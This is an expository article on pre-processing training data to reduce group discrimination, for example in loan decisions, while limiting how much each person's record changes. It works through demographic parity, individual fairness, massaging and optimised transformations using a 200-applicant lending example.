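# Reducing group discrimination in training data while limiting changes to individual records

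## Records, groups and the aims of a data transformation

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. Developers train these models to reproduce the decisions or outcomes in past records as closely as possible, and the institutions then apply them to new people. If the past decisions favoured one race or gender, the trained model usually does too. One family of remedies, called pre-processing, alters the records before training so that outcomes in the data depend less, or not at all, on a protected attribute such as race or gender.

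Each record describes a person, and a pre-processing method may edit that person's income, credit history or past loan decision. An edit that improves a group's statistics can leave a record that bears little relation to the person. The second aim is therefore to keep the changes to individual records small.

### How a model inherits past decisions

Suppose a lender's loan officers turned down some creditworthy applicants over many years because of their race. Training a model on those decisions pushes the model to agree with the officers, prejudices included, because the fitting procedure does not distinguish refusals based on race from refusals based on poor credit.

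Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the size of this effect. They flipped a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. On the Adult data set, the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With the original labels, the model correctly recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. Flipping a fifth of the women's favourable labels raised that gap to 21 points, and flipping all of them raised it to 55. On a set of chest X-rays, the gap between men and women rose from 1 point to 48. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, the gap between racial groups did not change significantly.

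These models never received the protected attribute. They learned the bias through the other features, and how well those features predict the attribute seems to explain the difference between Adult and COMPAS. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing). The score was 0.93 for gender in Adult and 0.69 for race in COMPAS. When the other features predict group membership well, a model can learn to give worse results only to people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Otherwise it tends to spread the bias across everyone, and in COMPAS the advantaged group's results also fell. Randomly flipped labels only roughly approximate real prejudice, so the direction of these effects matters more than their size.

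### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means using the protected attribute itself to decide. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, arises when a rule does not use the attribute but relies on something correlated with it, so that outcomes differ widely between groups. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court stopped a power company from hiring by intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both largely correlated with race. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) builds on a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rule of thumb, under which a minority selection rate that is 80% of the majority's or less suggests disparate impact. An employer may still defend such a result as a business necessity.

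In US lending, the legal status of indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is now in dispute. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide, leaves open whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Disparate impact still applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers many home loans, and under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued over the rule on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

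The statistical problem is the same however the courts rule. Deleting the protected attribute from the data, an obvious remedy, rules out direct discrimination but does nothing about indirect discrimination. According to Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, it may even conceal indirect discrimination. Without the attribute, nobody can compare the groups.

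Deleting the protected attribute does not prevent discrimination, because other features often carry the same information. US lenders once practiced redlining, refusing mortgages in ZIP codes where mostly minorities lived, without needing to know an applicant's race. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They cite an informal study in which a man's Facebook friends were used to predict whether he was gay, based on the sexual preferences of the male friends, so removing his own stated preference would hide very little.

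Feldman and colleagues test for this risk by training a predictor of the protected attribute on the other features and computing its balanced error rate (BER), the average of its error rates in the two groups. A BER of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If some predictor does much better, indirect discrimination is possible on these data. Their proof comes close to giving a method for it, which is to approve everyone the predictor places in the majority.

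But an average over whole groups can miss a feature that identifies only a few members. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) imagines a yes/no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. If 2% of members have a "yes", a predictor that guesses membership from the feature misclassifies the other 98% and nobody else, which gives a BER of 0.49. Yet every "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can treat those few people differently. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, therefore tests each feature in the region where it reveals the most about group membership.

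Lenders who find such a proxy typically remove it, which makes their predictions less accurate because proxies often carry legitimate information too. Length of credit history, for example, helps to predict repayment but also indicates age. Sharma instead alters the feature, here by trimming its values, so that it reveals less about age but keeps some of its ability to predict repayment.

### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

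Altering a feature before training is called pre-processing. In-processing changes the learning algorithm, often by adding a penalty for unequal outcomes to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's decisions without changing the model. For example, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, take any existing credit score and choose a separate approval threshold for each group. In-processing is the most studied of the three. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite a 2024 review that counted 212 publications on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing.

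The reasons for altering the data are mostly practical. The data holder does not need to know or control how the records will be used. Any model can be trained on them, and a bank or public agency can publish them for others to use. In-processing, by contrast, requires access to the training code. Post-processing with group thresholds requires every applicant's protected attribute at the time of decision, and using it then may itself count as direct discrimination. Feldman and colleagues also report that, in their own comparison, classifiers trained on their altered data were more accurate than those produced by rival fairness procedures at any given level of fairness. They think this is probably because users can train any strong classifier on the altered data.

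A model fitted to altered records works properly only on records altered in the same way, so the pipeline of Calmon and colleagues also transforms each new applicant's record before the model makes its prediction. A bad edit can therefore determine the outcome of a new application, as well as distort a record in the training data.

### Measures for groups and for individuals

Let S denote the protected attribute, X a person's other features (income, savings, credit history) and Y the outcome, where 1 is favourable and 0 is unfavourable. A transformation turns X and Y into X̂ and Ŷ. Methods differ in which variables they change. Feldman and colleagues change X and keep Y, while Calmon and colleagues change both X and Y and keep S. A separate symbol, Ỹ, denotes the decision of a model trained on the data.

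The running example is a lender with 200 loan applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The lender approves 60 applicants from A and 40 from B.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable outcomes in all groups. For transformed data this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B),

and the same formula applies to the original outcomes Y or to a model's decisions Ỹ. The lender's original decisions have rates of 0.60 and 0.40, so the gap is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Expressed as a ratio the rates give 0.67, which falls short of the 80% rule.

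Hardt and colleagues have two complaints about demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in A and unqualified people in B, provided the percentages match. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, parity forbids even a perfect prediction of who will repay. Their own measures bring in the true outcome, so for these Y has to mean actual repayment instead of the lender's past decision. Equality of opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups:

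P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B).

The 8-point gap in the Adult experiment was of this kind. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default (Y = 0). If the 60 and the 40 approved applicants were exactly the ones who would repay, the lender would satisfy equalized odds despite the 20-point gap in approval rates.

Both measures are reliable only if Y is accurate, and past records may be inaccurate. They also compare a model's decisions with Y, but no model exists yet at the pre-processing stage. Calmon and colleagues therefore treat error rates as less relevant to their work and focus on outcome rates by group.

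Individual distortion measures how much a transformation changes one person's record, which the group measures do not track. It is a distance δ between the record before the transformation, (x, y), and the record after it, (x̂, ŷ), and it equals zero if nothing has changed. Someone must choose how to define δ. It could count the altered fields, or it could assign a large distance to moving a very low credit score to a very high one and a small distance to moving it to the neighbouring band. Many transformations are partly random, so the same record can come out differently on two runs. For these, the usual measure is the expected distortion.

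Individual fairness compares two people with each other. Dwork and colleagues introduced it partly because a hostile firm can meet demographic parity by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group, and then point to their failures as a reason to avoid the group in future. Their principle is that people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar treatment. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for a person with features x. The requirement, known in mathematics as a Lipschitz condition, is that for every two people x and x′

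D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the people, D is the distance between their outcomes and L is a constant. Dwork and colleagues set L to 1. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may then differ by at most 0.1 in their chance of approval, so if one has a 70% chance, the other must have between 60% and 80%. A plain cut-off on a finely graded score breaks the condition. Applicants just above and just below the line are nearly identical, and their outcomes are as far apart as outcomes can be. This is why the definition works with probabilities.

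The choice of the metric d is critical, and it depends on the purpose. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021) note in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* that two people may be similar for college admission but not for a loan. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying such a metric is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

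How much a transformation distorts the data does not determine whether it preserves individual fairness. Subtracting 50 points from everyone's credit score changes every record but leaves the distances between people the same. If a lender refused two identical applicants, changing one refusal to an approval alters only one record but gives two identical people different outcomes.

The remaining quantity is utility, meaning how well the transformed data still serve their purpose. One measure is how close the joint distribution of X̂ and Ŷ is to that of X and Y. A bank might want the two to be close if it hopes to learn a lending policy similar to its present one. The other measure is the accuracy of a model trained on the transformed data. Feldman and colleagues observe that a drop in accuracy may be welcome if the old accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions. Calmon and colleagues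 combine low discrimination, low distortion and high utility in a single optimisation problem.

Comparing two distributions directly is hard when records have dozens of fields, so some transformations use a neural network to compare them. They borrow from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced and tested on images. In a GAN, a generator G turns random noise z into artificial records, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that each record it receives is real. Training alternates between the two. First D takes one or more small steps to increase E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], which is high when D scores real records x near 1 and artificial ones near 0. Then G takes a step to decrease the second term, the only one it affects, by producing records that D scores as more likely to be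 real. With unlimited data and network capacity, training ends when the artificial records have exactly the same distribution as the real ones and D gives every record a probability of one half. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the limitations in practice that training can cycle without settling, and that it can collapse, so that the generator produces only a few kinds of record.

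## Why closing a group gap means changing individual records

### A transformation that passes every group test

Suppose the lender replaces every applicant's features and outcome with a random draw from the records of all 200 applicants, ignoring the protected attribute. Calmon and colleagues use this transformation to explain why their method needs a limit on individual distortion. Applicants from A and B now have the same 50% chance of approval, the rate among all 200, so the expected gap is zero. With so few people, chance would still leave a gap of several points in any one run. The joint distribution of X̂ and Ŷ matches that of X and Y, so utility, measured as closeness to the original data, is also perfect.

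Yet each record is unrelated to the person named on it. Each outcome has an even chance of changing, so the lender changes 100 of the 200 outcomes on average. It also scrambles everyone's income and credit history. Calmon and colleagues worry most about people who apply later, because their pipeline transforms new records too, and the model would judge each new applicant on someone else's record.

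Adding more group measures would not expose the problem. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) study criteria that compare the average of some function of the data in two groups. For demographic parity, that function is the approval decision. They represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector, and each criterion checks that vector in one direction. A finite list of criteria leaves some directions unchecked, so if the groups differ at all, some other criterion fails even when every criterion on the list holds. Every possible criterion holds only when the two groups have identical distributions. Random replacement makes the distributions identical, so the transformed data passes any group test.

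The same paper contains an argument that such thorough scrubbing can make a score useless. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would really repay a loan, and that the lender wants scores to have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among repayers and defaulters separately. A's scores are then a 60:40 mixture of repayers' and defaulters' scores, and B's are a 40:60 mixture of the same two distributions. The mixtures can match only if repayers and defaulters have the same distribution of scores, which makes the score useless for predicting repayment. Matsui Smola and Smola show that partial scrubbing can keep some of the predictive signal, but the more the groups' repayment rates differ, the more fairness the lender gives up to keep a given amount of signal.

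### The fewest outcomes that must change

Random replacement changes far more than parity requires. Let r be the approval rate that both groups will share. Group A starts with 60 approvals and must end with 100r, so if r is at most 0.6, at least 60 − 100r of its outcomes change. Group B starts with 40, so if r is at least 0.4, at least 100r − 40 of its outcomes change. The total is

(60 − 100r) + (100r − 40) = 20.

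Any common rate r from 40% to 60% requires the same 20 changes, because r cancels out of the total. Outside that range the total rises, because both groups' rates then have to move in the same direction.

| Common approval rate | Changes in A | Changes in B | Total changes | Loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 approvals withdrawn | none | 20 | 80 |
| 50% | 10 approvals withdrawn | 10 refusals reversed | 20 | 100 |
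| 60% | none | 20 refusals reversed | 20 | 120 |
| 70% | 10 refusals reversed | 30 refusals reversed | 40 | 140 |

The chosen rate determines which group's records change and how many loans the lender makes. At 40%, every change is a refusal of someone in A whom the lender had approved. At 60%, nobody loses a loan, but the lender has to fund 20 more.

When the groups are the same size, every common rate between their current rates requires the same number of changes. When the sizes differ, moving the smaller group to the larger group's rate requires the fewest. If A had 150 applicants (90 approved) and B still had 100 (40 approved), raising B to 60% would take 20 changes, while lowering A to 40% would take 30. Keeping the total at 130 approvals, for a common rate of 52%, would take 12 changes in each group, or 24 in all.

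A lottery can spread the risk of a change over more people. In the original example, the lender could withdraw each approval in A and reverse each refusal in B with probability 1/6. The expected number of changes is still 20, but nobody faces more than a one-in-six chance of a changed outcome, whereas without the lottery 20 people face a certain change.

The same arithmetic limits any model that predicts the recorded outcomes. If a model approves 50 people in a group where the data contain 60 approvals, it gets at least 10 people wrong. So under parity, the error rates in A and B add up to at least 0.20. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a lower bound of this kind on the joint error in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is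 0.10 here. These errors are measured against the recorded Y, however, which may itself reflect prejudice.

### Whose outcomes to change

The count of 20 doesn't determine which 20 people's records to change. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) is the standard source for choosing them, using a procedure called massaging. *On the Fairness of 'Fake' Data in Legal AI* (2020) describes the steps. A model ranks everyone by how likely they are to belong to the favourable class. One list holds the refused members of the disadvantaged group, from most to least likely, and another holds the approved members of the other group, from least to most likely. The procedure then flips the outcome of the person at the top of each list, removes both people from the lists and repeats this a set number of times (M).

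Each pair of flips lowers A's approval rate by 1/100 and raises B's by 1/100, so closing a gap of 0.20 takes M = 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 10 pairs. The number of approvals stays at 100. The changes fall on people near the borderline, for whom a different decision was most plausible. This is better than flipping people at random, but the ranking comes from a model fitted to the same discriminatory decisions, so it may score a strong applicant in B too low to ever reach the top of the list.

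A flipped label can also affect someone who was never in the data. *On the Fairness of 'Fake' Data in Legal AI* describes a hypothetical new defendant, Plato, who is outside the protected group and whose case resembles a set of past cases with favourable outcomes. Massaging changes those outcomes to unfavourable ones, so Plato's prediction rests on outcomes that no court reached. Parity in the data also doesn't ensure parity in the trained model. In the experiments in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015), massaging removed some of the discrimination, but imprecisely, and at some acceptance rates it overcorrected and produced discrimination in the opposite direction.

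A lender who reversed the ten weakest refusals in B instead of the ten strongest would reach the same parity. Dwork and colleagues give examples in which parity holds but the wrong people are selected, even without bad intentions. Suppose that the most talented members of one group study engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the reverse holds in the rest of the population. An employer who looks for talent among people in finance will pick the wrong members of the first group, and may still select from both groups at equal rates. In another example, a company shows an advert equally often to both groups, but only to the members of one group who are likely to want the product and the members of the other who are not. Exposure satisfies parity, but a click on the advert is strong evidence of group membership.

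### When fairness between individuals produces parity

The Lipschitz condition, a form of individual fairness, rules out such choices. Whether it also closes the gap between groups depends on how the groups differ.

Suppose the applicants fall into two credit bands and the lender approved exactly those in the strong band, 60 in A and 40 in B. People in the same band are at distance 0. The earthmover distance between the groups is the smallest average distance that A's members would have to move for A to have the same share of people in each band as B. Here, 20 of A's 100 members would have to move from the strong band to the weak one. If the bands are 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.20. If they are 0.5 apart, it is 0.10.

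Dwork and colleagues prove that under any rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition, the gap in approval rates between groups A and B is at most the earthmover distance between them. To see why, we can pair each member of A with a member of B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average is the earthmover distance. Within each pair, the chances of approval differ by at most the distance between the two people, so averaged over all pairs, the groups' approval rates differ by at most the earthmover distance.

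They also prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some Lipschitz rule has a gap exactly that large. With the bands 0.5 apart, the lender can approve strong applicants with probability 0.75 and weak ones with probability 0.25, which gives rates of 55% and 45%. With the bands 1 apart, the lender's original decisions are already individually fair, and the full 20-point gap remains. So the Lipschitz condition guarantees approximate parity only when the groups are close together. Some rules can do better than the guarantee. For example, giving everyone a 50% chance satisfies both requirements however far apart the groups are, but it ignores creditworthiness.

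Dwork and colleagues consider a case where two groups are far apart. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and nearly all its members have low credit scores. About the same number of people in the majority have low scores, and the rest of the majority have high ones. A lender advertises good terms to people with high scores and worse terms to everyone else. Parity would require the lender to show the good advert to the minority as often as to the majority. But the low-scoring majority members, who are similar to the minority, must then get the same treatment, so everyone ends up with the same chance of seeing each advert. Without parity, a hostile lender can replace the advert for low scorers with an offensive message, which drives away almost the whole minority and keeps most of the majority.

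Their proposal for this situation is to insist on parity and to keep the Lipschitz condition within each group, but to relax it between groups. The procedure has three steps:

1. Match each member of one group to a member of the other, or to a lottery over several members, so that together the matches cover the other group evenly. Similar people must get similar matches, and the average distance between a person and their match should be as small as possible.
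2. Choose a Lipschitz rule for the second group alone, counting the lender's losses on both groups.
3. Give each member of the first group the treatment of their match.

In the example with bands 1 apart, B's 40 strong applicants match strong applicants in A. Of B's 60 weak applicants, 20 must also match strong applicants in A. Because the 60 are indistinguishable, each has a one-in-three chance of such a match. If the rule for A is still to approve the strong and refuse the weak, B now has 40 + 20 = 60 expected approvals, the same as A.

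The drawback is that a weak applicant in B has a one-in-three chance of a loan, while an equally weak applicant in A has none. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on such violations of the Lipschitz condition. They consider each first-group member's largest violation against anyone in the second group, and show that the average of these is at most the average distance of the matching. In the example, both are 0.20.

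They give two reasons for compromising here. Information about distances between groups may be less reliable than information about distances within them, and the metric may not reflect potential that "may be undeveloped because of unequal access to resources". On that second view, the strongest members of the two groups are comparable whatever their measured scores, and one should look for a new metric that brings the groups together while staying as close as possible to the old one.

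### Corrections that depend on group membership

Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that breaching the Lipschitz condition between groups is unavoidable under certain assumptions. The lender keeps its model fixed and corrects only the scores, choosing the correction with the smallest squared change. Group fairness means that the corrected scores are fully independent of S, and individual fairness means the Lipschitz condition. If the original scores depend on S, they argue, this correction must depend on S as well. So for some score, an applicant from A and an applicant from B who both started with that score end up with different ones. Because the distance between their original scores was zero, the condition requires their corrected scores to be equal, whatever the constant L.

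Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 and group B's between 0.3 and 0.7. The smallest correction that closes the gap lowers every score in A by 0.1 and raises every score in B by 0.1, so both groups range from 0.4 to 0.8. If an applicant from A and an applicant from B both had 0.6 before the correction, the one from A now has 0.5 and the one from B has 0.7.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth assumption. A lender that gave everyone the same score would satisfy independence and the Lipschitz condition without using S, but it would change the scores far more than necessary. The argument also requires the groups' scores to overlap, because otherwise no two people from different groups would have the same score.

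Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, state these conditions and prove a stronger result. They exclude constant and purely random predictions as useless, and assume that the original predictions violate parity and that the correction applies to every possible prediction in every group. The smallest correction to full parity then violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant, and so does every partial correction that gives the best trade-off between accuracy and parity. With a tenth of the correction in the example, the two applicants at 0.6 end up at 0.59 and 0.61, which violates the condition for every constant because the distance between them was zero.

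Adding random noise does not avoid this result, though randomness sometimes avoids results like it. Xu and Strohmer show that if the noise averages zero, the two applicants' expected scores still differ, and that if the noise has the same distribution in both groups, the distributions of the two applicants' scores still differ.

Some experimental evidence also points to this conflict. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports that individual fairness fell when Zhou edited the Adult data set with a tool that moves data toward group parity. This result covers only one tool and one data set. The theorems are more general, but they use a very strict standard that prohibits any difference between people with identical scores.

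### What a limit on distortion does for pairs

A limit on how far each record moves gives a looser protection to pairs of people. Suppose that the transformation moves no record by more than c, and that the distance is a true metric, meaning among other things that a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Take two people with records x₁ and x₂. One way from x̂₁ to x̂₂ goes back to x₁, across to x₂ and on to x̂₂, so

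d(x̂₁, x̂₂) ≤ d(x̂₁, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + d(x₂, x̂₂) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + 2c.

Swapping the old and new records gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the distance between two people changes by at most 2c. The scores above reach this limit, since each moved by 0.1 and two applicants who had been identical ended up 0.2 apart.

If the limit applies to each record's expected distortion, as in the distortion budgets of Calmon and colleagues, the same reasoning bounds the expected change in distance. But their distortion measure doesn't have to be a true metric, and without one the bound may not hold. For example, they allow a measure that is 0 for acceptable changes and 1 for unacceptable ones. If moving one credit band counts as 0 and moving further counts as 1, one applicant can move up a band while another from the same band moves down. Both records have zero distortion, but the two applicants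 are now two bands apart.

The bound is also uninformative when c is large. If the lender flips 20 outcomes outright, each of them changes by 1, the most an outcome can change. Then c is 1 and 2c is 2, but two outcomes can differ by at most 1. Under the lottery with probability 1/6, c is 1/6. An originally approved applicant in A now has a 5/6 chance of approval, and an originally refused applicant in B has a 1/6 chance. The difference between them shrinks from 1 to 2/3, a change of exactly 2c.

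Suppose a trained model gives outcomes less than τ apart to any two people whose records are less than ε apart. Xu and Strohmer prove that if the transformation moves every record by at most c, then people whose original records were less than ε − 2c apart still get outcomes less than τ apart. The guarantee covers fewer pairs of people as c grows, and none once 2c reaches ε.

Preserving the distances between people doesn't guarantee that their records change only slightly. Adding the same number to everyone's credit score preserves every distance, however large the number is. That shift keeps people in the same order. On a scale from 300 to 850, replacing each score x with 1,150 − x also preserves every distance, but it turns the best applicant into the worst. Benítez-Peña and colleagues count a transformation as individually fair if it roughly preserves the distances between people, so this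 reversal fully meets their definition. For records to keep describing the same people, distortion has to be limited separately.

The triangle inequality also sets a minimum on how far records must move. For groups A and B to end up with identical distributions, the average movement in A plus the average movement in B must be at least the earthmover distance between their original distributions, so at least one record must move by half that distance or more. The 20 changed outcomes are an example, with each flip counting as a movement of 1. Methods that shift features toward a shared distribution with the least movement are designed to get as close to this minimum as possible.

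### Conditions under which the conflict disappears

Xu and Strohmer find that the conflict eases if similar people may receive somewhat different outcomes. They replace the Lipschitz condition with a tolerance that requires people less than ε apart to get outcomes less than τ apart. Two identical people can then get slightly different outcomes, which the Lipschitz condition forbids. By the same detour argument, the tolerance holds if no score moves by more than (τ − ε)/2. In the example, scores move by at most 0.1, so with ε = 0.05 the lender can reach full parity if it accepts τ = 0.25.

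If the lender insists on τ = 0.15, only half of the correction is certain to be compatible with it. Making that half moves each score by 0.05 and leaves half of the gap between the groups. In general, the lender can safely make a fraction (τ − ε)/2c of the correction.

Xu and Strohmer applied this to data on 20,454 law students, with race as the protected attribute and grade average as the outcome. For a linear regression, they put the largest possible shift in a predicted grade average at 0.959. Full parity is therefore guaranteed to be compatible with individual fairness only if nearly identical students may have predictions about 1.9 apart. Most students would see much smaller differences, but a guarantee to every individual has to cover the worst case.

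A different solution is to change what counts as similar. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) defines similarity in a corrected world where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. In its credit example, the attribute affects a person's debt and the amount they ask to borrow, which in turn affect the risk of default. Two people count as equal if these features match after correction and they also match on features the attribute does not affect, such as age. Both groups have the same base rate in the corrected world, so demographic parity, equalized odds and several other group measures can all hold at once, and equal people get equal treatment.

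Nobody can observe that world, so Leininger and colleagues approximate it with two pre-processing methods that adjust features according to a causal model. They report that a model trained on the adjusted data met several group criteria at once without losing predictive performance, both on US mortgage data and in simulations where they knew the corrected world.

The records still change. Suppose two applicants each owe $10,000, and the causal model attributes $2,000 of the second applicant's debt to discrimination. The correction lowers the second applicant's recorded debt to $8,000, so that applicant may get a loan that the first does not. A metric that compares the original records would count this as unequal treatment of identical people. Leininger and colleagues would reply that the two were never equal in the relevant sense. That reply depends on the causal model and on the assumption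 that the groups' different base rates come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection, which the data alone cannot establish.

In some settings, individual and group fairness do not conflict. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, study rankings of people, such as job candidates or dentists, over a long series of searches. They measure individual unfairness by comparing the attention each person receives over time with that person's relevance to the searches, and taking the worst case. They measure group unfairness the same way, using the average attention and relevance of each group's members. For a certain class of distance measures, they prove that group unfairness can never exceed individual unfairness, so a ranking that is fair to every individual is also fair to every group. This holds because each person is judged against their own relevance,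 and each group against the average relevance of its members. This standard differs from demographic parity, because a group with lower relevance scores receives less attention and the ranking still counts as fair, even if the scores themselves are the product of discrimination.

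## Setting an explicit limit on how far each record may change

Random replacement passes every group test because neither the group measures nor the utility measure depends on which record belongs to which person. The most direct remedy is to limit how far each record may change. Calmon and colleagues set one limit on group discrimination and another on the distortion of every kind of record, then use optimisation to find the transformation that meets both limits and keeps the data closest to the original.

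### A table of probabilities

The method needs data in categories, so a lender would first sort ages into bands and incomes into brackets. Each record is then one of a finite number of combinations of S, X and Y. For every combination, the transformation specifies the probability of each possible new record:

p(x̂, ŷ | s, x, y).

These probabilities form a table with one row for each combination a person can start with and one column for each combination of features and outcome they can end up with. To transform a record, the lender finds its row and draws a column at random, using the probabilities in that row. The protected attribute does not change. Solving the optimisation problem means finding the numbers in this table.

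If we ignore features, the table for the 200 loan applicants has four rows and two columns. The lottery from the previous section, which closes the gap by giving some applicants a one-in-six chance of a changed outcome, looks like this:

| Original record | Chance of ending approved | Chance of ending refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Group A, refused | 0 | 1 |
| Group B, approved | 1 | 0 |
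| Group B, refused | 1/6 | 5/6 |

### The limit on discrimination

Calmon and colleagues compare groups by the ratio of their rates. For every pair of groups s₁ and s₂, taken in either order, and for both outcomes y, the transformed data must satisfy

P(Ŷ = y | S = s₁) / P(Ŷ = y | S = s₂) ≤ 1 + ε.

In the lender's original data, group A's approval rate is 1.5 times group B's, so the data meet the limit only if ε is at least 0.5. Setting ε to 0.25 applies the 80% rule to both approvals and refusals, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. With ε at 0, the condition is demographic parity.

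Calmon, Wei and colleagues warn in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, the conference version of the same work, that the ratio may be unnecessarily restrictive when an outcome is rare. For example, rates of 1% and 2% are only one percentage point apart, but allowing that gap requires an ε of 1.

An alternative is to compare each group with a single target rate, which takes fewer comparisons when there are many groups. The simplest target is the overall rate in the original data, though this may preserve a bias that affected everyone. If S covers both race and gender, the limit applies to each combination, such as Black women, which is stricter than the usual legal practice of testing one attribute at a time. The limit can also apply within segments, such as applicants to the same university department, to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which one group's overall admission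 rate is lower only because more of its members applied to selective departments.

The limit on discrimination also restricts how well anyone can guess a person's group from the outcome. In the lender's original data, someone who guesses A for every approval and B for every refusal is right 60% of the time, or 1.2 times as often as by chance. Calmon and colleagues prove that if every group's rates are within a ratio of ε of the target, no one can guess correctly more than 1 + ε times as often as by always naming the largest group. This covers only guesses from Ŷ, and the features X̂ may still reveal a person's group because the limit does not apply to them.

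### A budget for every kind of record

The limit on individual distortion applies to each row of the table separately. For every combination of s, x and y,

E[δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | S = s, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c(s, x, y).

The left side is the expected distortion for a person who starts with that record, and the right side is the limit on that distortion. Whoever runs the method chooses the distance δ, which sets how heavily each kind of change counts. They may also set different limits for different people.

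A single limit on average distortion would be simpler, but it would do little to protect people with unusual records. The average weights each profile by the number of people who have it. If only one applicant in 200 has a certain profile, a distortion of 10 to that record adds just 0.05 to the average, so the optimisation could change rare profiles drastically and still meet the limit. Setting a separate limit for each profile restricts changes to rare profiles as well as common ones.

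A drawback of this protection is that a uniform budget may have to exceed the average change per record. Parity in the loan example takes 20 changes among 200 people, an average of 0.1 per record. Only the 60 approved applicants in A and the 60 refused applicants in B can be changed, and the other 80 people's unused budget cannot be transferred to them, so the uniform budget has to be higher than 0.1.

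To see how much higher, suppose that each outcome may change with probability at most q. The gap shrinks fastest if the lender withdraws every approval in A with probability q, reverses every refusal in B with probability q, and changes nothing else. The approval rates become 0.60 − 0.60q and 0.40 + 0.60q, so the smallest possible gap is

0.20 − 1.2q.

It reaches zero at q = 1/6. Below that, no transformation of the outcomes achieves parity in expectation.

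| Largest chance of a change (q) | Rate in A | Rate in B | Smallest gap | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 43% | 14 points | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 0.17 |
| 1/6 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The 80% rule needs a q of only about 0.074. If the lender refuses to withdraw any approvals, the smallest possible gap is 0.20 − 0.6q, so parity needs a q of 1/3. Protecting people from losing their approvals therefore doubles the chance of a change for the others.

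Prices and budgets together determine which changes can happen:

- An infinite price forbids a change completely, whatever the budget.
- A budget of zero forbids every change with a price above zero, for that kind of record only.
- A finite price p under a budget c allows a change with probability at most c/p. At a price of 2 and a budget of 0.5, for instance, at most a quarter of the records in a row can change in that way.
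- If δ is 0 for acceptable changes and 1 for unacceptable ones, the budget is simply the largest permitted chance of an unacceptable change.

Because the limit applies to an expected value, a finite penalty always leaves some chance of an extreme change. A referee of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017) raised this in the published NIPS reviews, giving the example of a highly suitable loan applicant whose features change drastically, though with low probability. An infinite penalty prevents such changes, but only the ones someone thought to list.

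### Keeping the data close to the original

Within the two limits, the method keeps the joint distribution of (X̂, Ŷ) as close as possible to that of (X, Y). Calmon and colleagues measure the difference with either the KL divergence, a standard measure from information theory, or the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions in the share of each combination of values and halves the total.

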